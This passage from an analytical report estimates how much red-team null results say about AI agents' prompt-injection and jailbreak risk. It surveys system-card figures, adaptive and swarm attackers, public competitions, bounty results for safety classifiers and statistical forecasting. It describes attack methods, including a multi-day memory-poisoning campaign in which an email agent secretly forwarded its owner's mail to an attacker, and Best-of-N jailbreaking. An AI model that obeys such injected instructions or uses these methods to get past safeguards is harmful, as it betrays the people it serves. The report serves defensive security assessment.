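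The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons, which varied the model and the training method. Apart from the gap between 19 and 11, the differences were only one or two tasks out of 40. This is weak evidence that a larger collection is worse, but it suggests that a larger collection need not be better.

Directly measuring how varied the collections were gives better evidence. He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each successful injection, then reduced the descriptions to a small dictionary of basic techniques. Another language model rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well this dictionary explained attacks from a separate set. If an automated attacker keeps discovering techniques that other attackers also use, the rating should rise as its collection grows.

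On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or drifted downwards after the first two of nine stages. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these are based on wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. When He and colleagues rewarded new techniques instead, the rating reached about 0.60. The ratings depend on the judgement of language models and on a single set of comparison attacks, so their exact values matter less than the fact that two of the three stopped rising.

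These collections held successful attacks, but the same reasoning applies to failed ones. Suppose a red team reports that 7,000 injections failed, and an audit finds that they are 350 rewordings of each of 20 techniques. Treating them as independent gives a bound of 0.04%. If outcomes within a technique have a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect is 35.9, the effective number of attempts is 195 and the bound is 1.5%. More rewordings of those techniques could never raise the effective number above 20/0.1 = 200.

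Training agents on more varied attacks helped defend them, but did not make a fixed test set much better at predicting what a persistent attacker could do. Zorz reports that ready-made injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against agents that He and colleagues had trained this way. Attackers who could rewrite an injection about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

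### Injection figures in system cards

Developers publish their own injection results in system cards, usually as percentages. To interpret a percentage, an owner needs to know which attacks the developer used, how many attempts it made at each scenario, and whether the attacks adapted to the model.

OpenAI added injection results to its GPT-5.6 card on 3 August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the lowest rate was for direct chat-window attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave very different figures.

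| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, direct attacks by GPT-Red | about 0.05% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 3.1% |
| OpenAI, indirect attacks, average | 3.77% |
| Trajectory Labs, Codex with automatic review | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs, Codex with full access | 19.03% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |

The largest per-attempt rate is about 380 times the smallest. The 0.05% rate doesn't apply to an email agent, because strangers who attack it by email are making indirect attacks.

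Anthropic also reports that on the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate rises within 15 attempts from 0.2% to 2.0% for Opus 5, and from 0.5% to 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a set of strong attacks succeeded against an older model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%, so the single-attempt rate alone was not enough to predict them.

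Developers also choose different tests, which makes their cards hard to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with a set of attacks from Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, with the automated attacker Shade, and in 129 browser environments of its own. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used an internal test of connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1 its "most robust model to date" on an external injection benchmark. That ranks the model against Anthropic's earlier ones, but an owner can't use it in a calculation without a rate and a number of attempts.

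OpenAI wrote in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This was about alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour by the model itself, but it applies equally to injection.

The Shade results in Anthropic's September card come closest to what an owner needs, because they include the number of scenarios, the attempts at each, the share of scenarios that Shade broke and what Shade had trained on. Shade's attacks on Sonnet 5 with probes succeeded 0.09% of the time, the same rate as attacks on the Claude models without added safeguards in the Trajectory Labs test. Only about seven of Shade's 8,000 attempts succeeded, but those successes came from five scenarios.

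## Attackers who adapt and wait

The attacks in a fixed test set stay the same when they fail, but a real attacker can adapt by studying the defence and its refusals and writing a different attack. A patient attacker can keep doing this for weeks or months. Several groups have compared adaptive attackers with fixed attacks on the same or similar targets. The adaptive attackers usually do much better, though how much better depends on the target model, the attacker's skill and what the attacker can see.

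### Twelve defences attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

Three of the four attack methods were automated, and each repeatedly generated attacks, scored them and used the scores to produce better ones. One used gradients, which estimate how a small change in the text would affect the model's output. Another trained an attacking model by rewarding it for successes, and the third had a language model rewrite the best attacks found so far. For the fourth, Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers chose whichever method seemed most likely to break each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand.

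| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90%, except PIGuard (71%) |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | above 80% and 95% |

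On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

The jump from 1% to 95% exaggerates the effect of learning, because an adaptive attacker also gets many more tries. With a 1% chance of success per try, 300 independent tries would give a 95% chance of at least one success without any learning. On a selected group of scenarios, the fixed attacks never succeeded, automated search succeeded in 69%, and the competitors together succeeded in all of them. The competitors' result may partly reflect how many of them there were. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them would break it.

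Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken and deliberately set aside how hard that would be. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their search program received the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider would rarely see. Inside knowledge wasn't always necessary, though. MELON, one of the defences, runs the agent a second time with a different request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. The search program beat MELON 76% of the time without any knowledge of how it worked, and 95% with full knowledge.

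### Learning with the same number of tries

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of learning from that of repeated attempts by giving a language model the same number of queries to a target under two conditions. The model either wrote every attack independently or revised its earlier attacks after seeing how they had fared. Revising worked better, especially when the number of queries was large.

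The usual formula for repeated attempts doesn't account for an attacker's learning, so it understates the chances of an attacker who learns. Clustered successes have the opposite effect, as the Shade results showed. An owner who knows only the per-attempt rate can't tell which effect is larger.

Attackers can also carry lessons from one target to the next. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built an attacker from 16 agents that exchange notes and share their best attempts. They tested it on 100 scenarios in which the injection is meant to make an agent call an unrelated tool. In one experiment, the target was Gemini 3.8 Flash and the attacker started with no prepared strategies. A swarm running on Gemini 4 Argon broke 65 scenarios within 150 tries each when it kept no record of what had worked, and 95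 when it could save successful strategies and use them in later scenarios. For a weaker swarm, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash itself, the number rose from 9 to 39.

Kaur's formulas require each campaign to start from nothing, so that the trials are independent. A red team that follows this rule gets a valid count of failed campaigns, but it can't build on earlier campaigns, which is one of a real attacker's main advantages.

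### A null result that a better attacker overturned

Kurakin and colleagues also varied the attacker while keeping the targets the same. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios each swarm broke within 150 tries.

| Model running the attack | Against Gemini 3.7 Flash | Against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18 | 23 | 0 |
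| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69 | 66 | 13 |

The first three swarms had no successes against Gemini 4 Argon. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound on the share of scenarios that such a swarm can break is 2.95%. The fourth swarm broke 13% with the same number of tries, and 34% when it could use all 320 of its tries. The bound may well have been right for the weaker attackers, but it didn't apply to the stronger one.

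This finding also means that a null result can go out of date even if the agent doesn't change. Attackers get access to better models too, so an owner who relies on last year's automated red team is assuming that this year's attackers are no more capable than that red team was.

The 34% isn't a rate of compromise. The injections asked for harmless actions, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises harm. They argue that an attacker could combine harmless steps to cause harm, which is plausible, but a model might still refuse many openly harmful requests. They also switched off Google's safeguards outside the model. In a separate test with those safeguards on, a swarm running on GLM-5.3 broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios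 on Gemini 3.6 Flash, with 25 tries at each. Without the safeguards, and with 150 tries, the same attacking model broke about 89% of the harmless scenarios. The two tests differ too much to show how much the safeguards contributed.

### Public competitions since 2025

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long public competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to show 44 forbidden behaviours. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The per-model success rates that Gray Swan (2025) published ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. Yet participants eventually got every model to show every behaviour.

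The leaderboard suggests that some individuals broke nearly every target on their own. Five people tied for first place with 924 unique breaks each, out of 968 combinations of model and behaviour. If each combination counted once, each of the five eventually broke about 95% of the targets, although only about one attempt in thirty succeeded across the competition.

Those models are now old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes the successor competition, held in late 2025, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded for 24 of the 37 behaviours.

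Participants tried less often than in the earlier competition, which may explain part of the apparent improvement. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per behaviour, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning faced about 2,500 per behaviour. If people had spread their attempts evenly, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt would be about 0.9% for each unbroken behaviour. At a true rate of 0.1%, a behaviour would stay unbroken 72% of the time after 324 attempts, but only 8% of the time after 2,500. Successes against each model also rose roughly linearly with attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. But some of those successes were repeated breaks of the same weak behaviours, so the trend doesn't show that the other 24 would have been broken with more attempts.

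The competition's rules gave attackers inside knowledge but let them place text in only one fixed spot. The agent responded in a single turn, so attackers couldn't build up trust over several exchanges.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The latest comparable event, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, began in October with $300,000 in prizes. New scenarios were due to appear weekly until 2 November (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026). Reflection, one of the sponsors, says the targets are production agent harnesses, so the event should reveal more about deployed agents than the earlier ones did.

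Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks reused from the arena succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They think human red teaming may soon be unable to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Attacks on agents also take more technical skill than attacks on chatbots did, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn in an interview that fewer people are now both able and willing to try. This is another reason for caution about low rates, because a competition with fewer skilled entrants would record fewer successes even if the models hadn't improved.

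### A campaign over several days

In the competitions, each attempt began with a fresh copy of the agent. A deployed agent may remember earlier messages, including attacks that failed.

In *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*, Walsh describes a test from early April 2026 on an OpenClaw agent that ran on GPT-5.4 and summarised incoming email every hour. Walsh first tried to reproduce published exploits and then tried many other techniques, but none of these direct attacks succeeded. OpenClaw's developers had fixed many of the flaws reported in January and February, and the published demonstrations either used older or open models or didn't name the model. OpenClaw also used spotlighting, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken more than 95% of the time, so a defence that is weak by itself can still be useful alongside a newer model.

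Walsh then noticed that the agent had been saving parts of the failed emails in its notes, but not the warnings it had given its owner about them. Over several days, Walsh repeated a few false claims about whom the agent should trust, rarely needing more than four emails for each. Once the claims had reached the agent's long-term memory, it began to follow instructions from an outside address. Its first attempts failed for technical reasons. Walsh corrected the instructions, and the agent forwarded the owner's incoming mail to the attacker without telling the owner.

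A red team that stopped after the direct attacks would have reported a null result, and the bound would have been misleading because the formula assumes that a failed attempt leaves the target unchanged. Here the agent refused the emails but stored some of what they said, which made it easier to attack. Testers can restore the agent's memory after every attempt, which keeps the attempts independent but hides this weakness. Or they can leave the memory alone and count the whole series as one campaign. Either way, they should check what the agent has stored as well as what it has done.

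The technical failures show how friction can hide a compromise. The agent was already obeying the attacker, but no mail arrived at the attacker's address. Walsh found the cause in the agent's logs and points out that a real attacker couldn't have read them. That attacker might have given up, but they could also have downloaded OpenClaw for free and worked out the correct instructions on their own copy.

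This test may not generalise far. Walsh played both attacker and owner, and as the owner deleted the suspicious emails that the agent pointed out. A more worried owner might have investigated them. Walsh also works for IronCore Labs, which sells security products and advertises one at the top of the article.

### Automated search for reusable weaknesses

When an old exploit stops working, as several did for Walsh, a tester can't tell whether the developers removed the weakness or the attack just no longer fits the agent. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by saving attacks together with explanations of why they work.

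Before writing an attack, their program proposes an explanation and specifies what would disprove it. It then runs the attack, compares the agent's behaviour with the explanation, and keeps the explanation only after at least three confirmations. One explanation was that an agent accepts a claim of ownership without checking it, so seeing the agent check would count as evidence against it.

Mao and colleagues ran the program on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each with three open-weight models in place of the usual ones. It found 117 such weaknesses. They then gave it one attempt at each new task, with no feedback. It succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods, and had used fewer queries during its search than any of them.

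The gain looks smaller against a simpler baseline. Averaged over both agents and all three models, replaying the attacks published with the three benchmarks, without any search, succeeded 37.0% of the time, more often than any of the five rival methods.

| Benchmark | How the attacks arrive | Published attacks | Mao and colleagues' program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | conversation with the user | 60.0% | 76.1% |
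| AgentDyn | material the agent reads | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| DTap | both | 42.9% | 42.2% |

Search produced the largest relative gain on AgentDyn, which is the closest of the three to an attack on an email agent. An owner who replayed only the published AgentDyn attacks would have seen about a third of the successes that the adaptive program achieved. In AgentHazard the attacker is the user, so many of its successes wouldn't count as compromise by an outsider. The results are also weak evidence about Claude Code and Codex as most customers use them, since neither was running its maker's own model.

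### How far newer models have improved

The strongest evidence against pessimism is that many attacks from 2025 no longer work. Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the late 2025 competition on GPT-5.6, and none succeeded after they corrected a scoring error. GPT-Red, which could query the model and revise its attacks, succeeded less than 4% of the time in the same scenarios. Wallace and colleagues expect real attackers to do worse, because the test left out the safeguards around the model.

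VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without such safeguards and 0.5% with them. Quoting the first figure as the risk to customers exaggerates that risk about sixtyfold, at least for the attacks in that test.

Progress hasn't been uniform. OpenAI's robustness score on known attacks through connectors fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for its successor. For the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Schneier quotes attack success rates within 15 attempts of 30.4% (Terra) and 43.9% (Luna), compared with 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. The strongest swarm that Kurakin and colleagues tested broke 99 of 100 scenarios on each of three recent open-weight models. Knowing that a model is new is therefore a poor substitute for testing the particular model that an agent uses.

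#### Feedback that outsiders don't get

Many of these attackers had information that an outsider would lack. GPT-Red sometimes saw everything the target did after an injection, and the probabilities the target assigned to its words. Kurakin and colleagues tested one such advantage by showing a Gemini 3.8 Flash swarm the target's private reasoning. Within 150 tries, the swarm broke 39 scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash, up from 27 without the reasoning, and 8 against Gemini 4 Argon, up from 0. An owner can reasonably expect an attacker without this access to do worse.

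But attackers can make up for some of what they can't see by rehearsing. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent that customers could message. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

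The simulation needn't be perfect. Mao and colleagues took weaknesses they had found in one model and used them against another model in Claude Code. On average, these weaknesses worked 88% as often as ones found on the target itself. The results varied widely, though. Weaknesses found on MiniMax's model worked 43% of the time on Kimi, compared with 71% for those found on Kimi. An outsider who knows roughly what software an agent runs on can often prepare attacks using a different system, but one who guesses wrong may end up with attacks that work much less often.

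### Why published breaks overstate the danger

Researchers usually have something to publish only if they break the agent. Suppose 50 researchers each run a campaign with a 5% chance of success. On average, two or three succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 92%. If only the successes are published, readers will see about as many reports as if three researchers had tried, each with an 80% chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the reports, although each campaign is 16 times as likely to succeed in the second.

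This applies to Rehberger's break of Claude Code and to Walsh's campaign, although Walsh also describes the failures that came first. It applies less to the competitions, which record failed attempts as well as successes. The same is true of Nasr and colleagues, who report on all twelve defences, although they chose them to cover a range of techniques rather than at random.

Benchmarks can contain attacks selected in the same way. The organisers of the 2025 competition made a benchmark from 4,700 successful attacks. With a single query, these attacks broke 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, they broke nearly all of the behaviours on most models. These figures apply to an attacker who starts with a library of proven attacks, which is realistic for a criminal who buys one but not for a beginner.

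Companies have the opposite incentive, since a clean result helps sell a product. An owner who reads both company reports and researchers' blogs will see too many perfect scores and too many dramatic breaks, and the two biases won't necessarily cancel out.

### Which differences matter most

Red teams and real attackers differ in time, feedback, choice of attack route and freedom to retry. Of these, only feedback usually favours the red team. If testers could read the agent's logs or reasoning and used them to improve their attacks, their failure to break the agent is therefore stronger evidence of security than the same failure by testers without that access.

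Real attackers have an advantage over a red team because they are freer to retry, but an agent's owner can narrow the gap by paying for more attempts and letting the red team learn between them. The cost is mostly money, and automated attackers have greatly reduced it.

Time and choice of route are probably the most serious gaps, because more attempts of the same kind don't close them. Sending more emails in one afternoon could not have shown what Walsh's agent would remember several days later. The takeover of Ash through a private Discord channel was a similar case. In the 2025 competition, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. Both figures are too high to fit the overall rate, so they must come from a smaller set of attempts than the full 1.8 million, but the difference between them shows how much an attacker may gain by choosing the right route.

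If a red team has already failed several hundred times through one route, the agent's owner may learn more from a handful of attempts spread over a few weeks, through routes the team chooses, than from several hundred more through the same route.

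## How much effort attackers bring

Suppose a red team spends 100 effective hours on an agent and never compromises it. The longer a real attacker would keep trying, the less reassuring that result is. To estimate the campaign probability, the owner therefore needs a prior over attacker effort, which is a distribution over how much time, skill and automation attackers are likely to bring. Hours are a more convenient unit than attempts because a program can send a thousand rewordings in a minute, while a person may spend a day on one message.

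### Breaks per hour

If breaks arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). This falls to 5% when

λ = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*,

which is the rule of three with hours in place of attempts. For 100 hours the upper bound is about 3% per hour. At the bound, a campaign of *h* hours succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−λ*h*) = 1 − 0.05^(*h*/*T*).

| Length of the real campaign | Upper bound on its chance of success, after 100 clean hours |
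|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3% |
| 10 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 70% |
| 100 hours | 95% |

There is some old evidence about the assumption that the rate is constant. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers continuously recorded what they did. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) draws on this and similar experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers rarely succeed in the learning phase, while they are getting to know the system. They succeed much more often in the standard phase, when they try known methods, but rarely in the innovative phase, when they have to invent new ones. In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the rate were constant.

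The way a red team divides its hours among its members therefore matters. Suppose it takes ten hours to learn how an agent works. Ten people who spend ten hours each use all 100 hours on learning and never start the standard phase. Two people who spend 50 hours each have 80 hours left for the standard phase, which gives a bound of 3.7% per hour. An attacker who has already practised on a private copy of the same software can start in the standard phase, so only the red team's standard-phase hours are relevant to that attacker.

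A team that has run out of known methods succeeds less often per hour, so assuming a constant success rate overestimates what more of the same work would achieve. But when somebody publishes a new technique, such as Walsh's use of an agent's memory, it becomes a standard method for every attacker, and the hours of testing done before then become weaker evidence about the risk of compromise.

Jonsson and Olovsson could examine the intervals between breaches because the students breached their target repeatedly. A red team that never breaks the agent has no such intervals, so it has to assume the constant rate without testing it.

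### A null result and a break at Anthropic

Constitutional Classifiers are programs that check a chat model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe testing a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

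No participant found a universal jailbreak. The headline figure is "over 3,000" hours of red teaming, but the central estimate is 4,720, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues warn that this estimate may be too high because it relies partly on participants' own reports. Assuming 3,000 hours of red teaming, the upper bound on the discovery rate is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

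In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that was borderline universal.

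The break is compatible with the earlier null result. Even if the two systems were equally strong and the true rate was one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour test would find none 44% of the time. The rate is also very uncertain because it is based on one success, with a 95% interval from about one per 660 hours to one per 146,000.

The timing fits a constant rate less well. All four finished in the last two of the seven days, which would happen only 0.7% of the time if each were equally likely to finish on any day. Either a learning phase or the $10,000 and $20,000 prizes that Anthropic announced on the third day could explain the delay. A test that stopped after five days would have recorded no successes.

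#### How far this applies to agents

In these tests, attackers typed directly to a chat model. They needed a method that worked on every question, whereas someone attacking an email agent may need only one secret. In more than 30 of the 113 reports from the first test, attackers got at least half the available detail on the easiest question. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring reports exploited the grading and gave little real help. Still, the result would not have been null if one forbidden answer had counted as a success.

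The prototype was also very cautious and would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. One report at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let participants see up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged the output. Excluding that report is reasonable when judging the classifier, but if an owner had deployed the whole system, the attack would have succeeded.

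#### Later classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four more bounty programmes. The paper calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
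|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, with a probe inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version has the lowest rate per query, but the evidence that it is more secure is weaker than the totals suggest. If it were as weak as the first system and breaks were independent, a test of this size would still find at most one vulnerability about 15% of the time.

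Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability. The person who found it needed 30 hours, but at a rate of one vulnerability per 1,736 hours, a typical participant who spends 30 hours has only a 1.7% chance of finding one. The 30-hour figure understates the effort typically needed because it leaves out the hours of participants who found nothing.

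Whether a red team finds a universal jailbreak depends on who is looking. In a footnote about the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. An hour of a bounty participant's time is therefore not equivalent to an hour of an expert's, even on the same target.

### Expert hours

The best-known figures on expert time come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which summarises the Institute's first trends report from December 2025, reports that the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system the Institute tested remained vulnerable.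 In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given that month, Davies (2025) said the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

The experts always got in eventually, so these times don't have the selection problem of the bounty figures. They are a better guide to what a break would cost someone who can hire such experts. Seven hours of work is a large obstacle to a bored teenager, but a criminal group could hire an expert for that long for less than a day's wages.

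The effort an attack takes also depends on what the developer chose to protect. Davies reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the improved resistance to effort and investment, not to more capable models. An owner therefore can't assume that a model that resists experts seeking help with biological weapons will also resist their attacks through forwarded emails, because the developer may not have built a separate classifier for those. These figures are a year old and concern jailbreaks, so they give a rough idea of how much skill helps an attacker, but not of how long it would take to break any current agent.

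### When another attempt costs almost nothing

With automation, attackers can make many more attempts without working many more hours. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested an attack that needs persistence but hardly any skill. Their program makes random changes to a harmful request, such as odd capital letters, and keeps trying until the model complies or the budget runs out. On 159 requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded on 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time. Against GPT-4o, running 100 tries cost $9 and succeeded on 50% of requests.

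If all the requests to Claude had been equally hard, the 41% would imply a success rate of 0.53% per try, and 1,000 tries would have broken 99.5% of them. The actual curve rises more slowly because the easy requests fall first. Hughes and colleagues fitted it with a power law,

−log(success rate after *N* tries) = *aN*^(−*b*).

For Claude, the negative natural logarithm of the success rate is 0.89 after 100 tries and 0.25 after 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in tries divides it by about 3.6. Another hundredfold increase would bring it to 0.07, which corresponds to a success rate of 93% after a million tries.

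Forecasts of the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 tries, based on results from 1,000, were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that turned out weakest. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the curve is a clean power law. In Biroli's model, the exponent drifts upwards as the number of tries grows, so the attacker's remaining failures disappear faster than a fixed exponent predicts. That would fit the low forecasts, though Biroli tested only fairly small open models.

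Short tests can also rank attacks in the wrong order. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another on the first try but stronger by the fifteenth. The paper's method forecasts results at 1,000 tries from results at 100 by estimating how success rates vary between requests, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

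These methods don't help much after a null result, because they extrapolate from successes. If every attempt fails, there is no slope to fit. The attempts must also differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that differences can come only from randomness in the attack or in the target, so 10,000 identical messages to a model that always gives the same reply amount to one attempt. Biroli explicitly excludes attackers who revise each attempt after seeing the last one fail.

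### Forecasting from attacks that all failed

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes a method that works without any successful attacks, because it uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the forbidden behaviour. The following example illustrates the method with invented numbers.

1. Testers take 1,000 queries from the kind of traffic they expect and measure the elicitation probability of each. They can sample many replies, or for a specific forbidden text they can calculate its probability from the model's own probabilities for each word.
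2. They rank the queries. Suppose the best 1 in 100 have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the best 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴.
3. They take the negative logarithm, which gives 6 and 4. Looking at a tenfold rarer query has multiplied this number by two-thirds.
4. They assume the pattern continues. The number falls to 2.67 for the best 1 in 10,000 and to 1.78 for the best 1 in 100,000.
5. They convert back to probabilities, which gives about 0.2% and 1.7%.

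Even the best query in the test would have worked only about once in 10,000 replies, but the forecast for the best of 100,000 queries is about once in 60. The actual method fits its line to the ten highest-scoring queries, plotting −log(−log *p*) against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. A result from extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare maxima, gives some reason to expect these points to fall on a straight line.

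The forecasts were useful but rough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* reports that when researchers used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual risk. In a wider set of tests of the single worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

When the line is fitted to only ten points, one unusual query can change its slope, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. Many owners also rent a model and can't see its word probabilities, so they have to estimate them from samples. If they sample 500 replies to each attack, a probability of one in a million will almost always look like zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes importance sampling, which draws harmful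 outputs more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects for the difference. This could reduce the number of replies needed.

The forecast also fails if the attacks change, and its developers tested it only against attackers who don't adapt. An attacker who keeps improving an attack may reach a one-in-a-billion query in a few hundred steps. The method therefore works best for estimating the risk from mass mailings and other large-scale, unsophisticated attacks.

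### Setting the prior

Attackers vary widely in how persistent they are. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a free website where users try to extract secrets from language models. The median user made 18 attempts and the most active made 37,698, nearly 18% of the total. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but people eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried.

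A prior on attacker effort based on the median user would miss most of the risk, and so would one that ignored automation. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Some of this gap may reflect who chooses to automate. But on one challenge, 9 of the 16 people who used automation succeeded and none of the roughly 17 who worked by hand did, so a red team without automation would have found no successful attack.

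#### What the target is worth

The money at stake gives a rough idea of when attackers will stop. If breaks arrive at a rate of λ per hour and each is worth *V*, an hour of work earns λ*V* on average. An attacker whose time and computing cost *c* per hour can expect to profit only if the expected time to a break, 1/λ, is less than *V*/*c*. At $50 an hour, HackMyClaw's prize of $100 to $1,000 would justify 2 to 20 hours, and less given the competition from other participants. Live credentials that an attacker could turn into $100,000 would justify 2,000 hours.

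People also attack out of interest or for reputation. Anthropic's first bounty paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, about $20 an hour, and its public challenge paid $55,000, about $15 an hour. Criminals face deterrents that bounty hunters don't, such as the risk of arrest, but they can reuse an attack. At $50 an hour, an attack that works on 1,000 inboxes worth $50 each can repay 1,000 hours of preparation, while a single inbox would repay only one hour.

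The owner can then divide likely attackers into a few classes. The boundaries below are judgements, and the owner should adjust them to the agent.

| Attacker | Time spent on the attack | Skill and automation | Expected gain | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass mailer | Minutes, spread over many targets | Copies a known attack and sends it automatically | Small per target | One-off emails to Fiu |
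| Curious amateur | Minutes to a few hours | Works by hand | Amusement or a small prize | Median Crucible user |
| Skilled individual | Tens of hours | Rehearses on a copy, automates some of the work | Thousands of dollars | Classifier bounties, Walsh's campaign |
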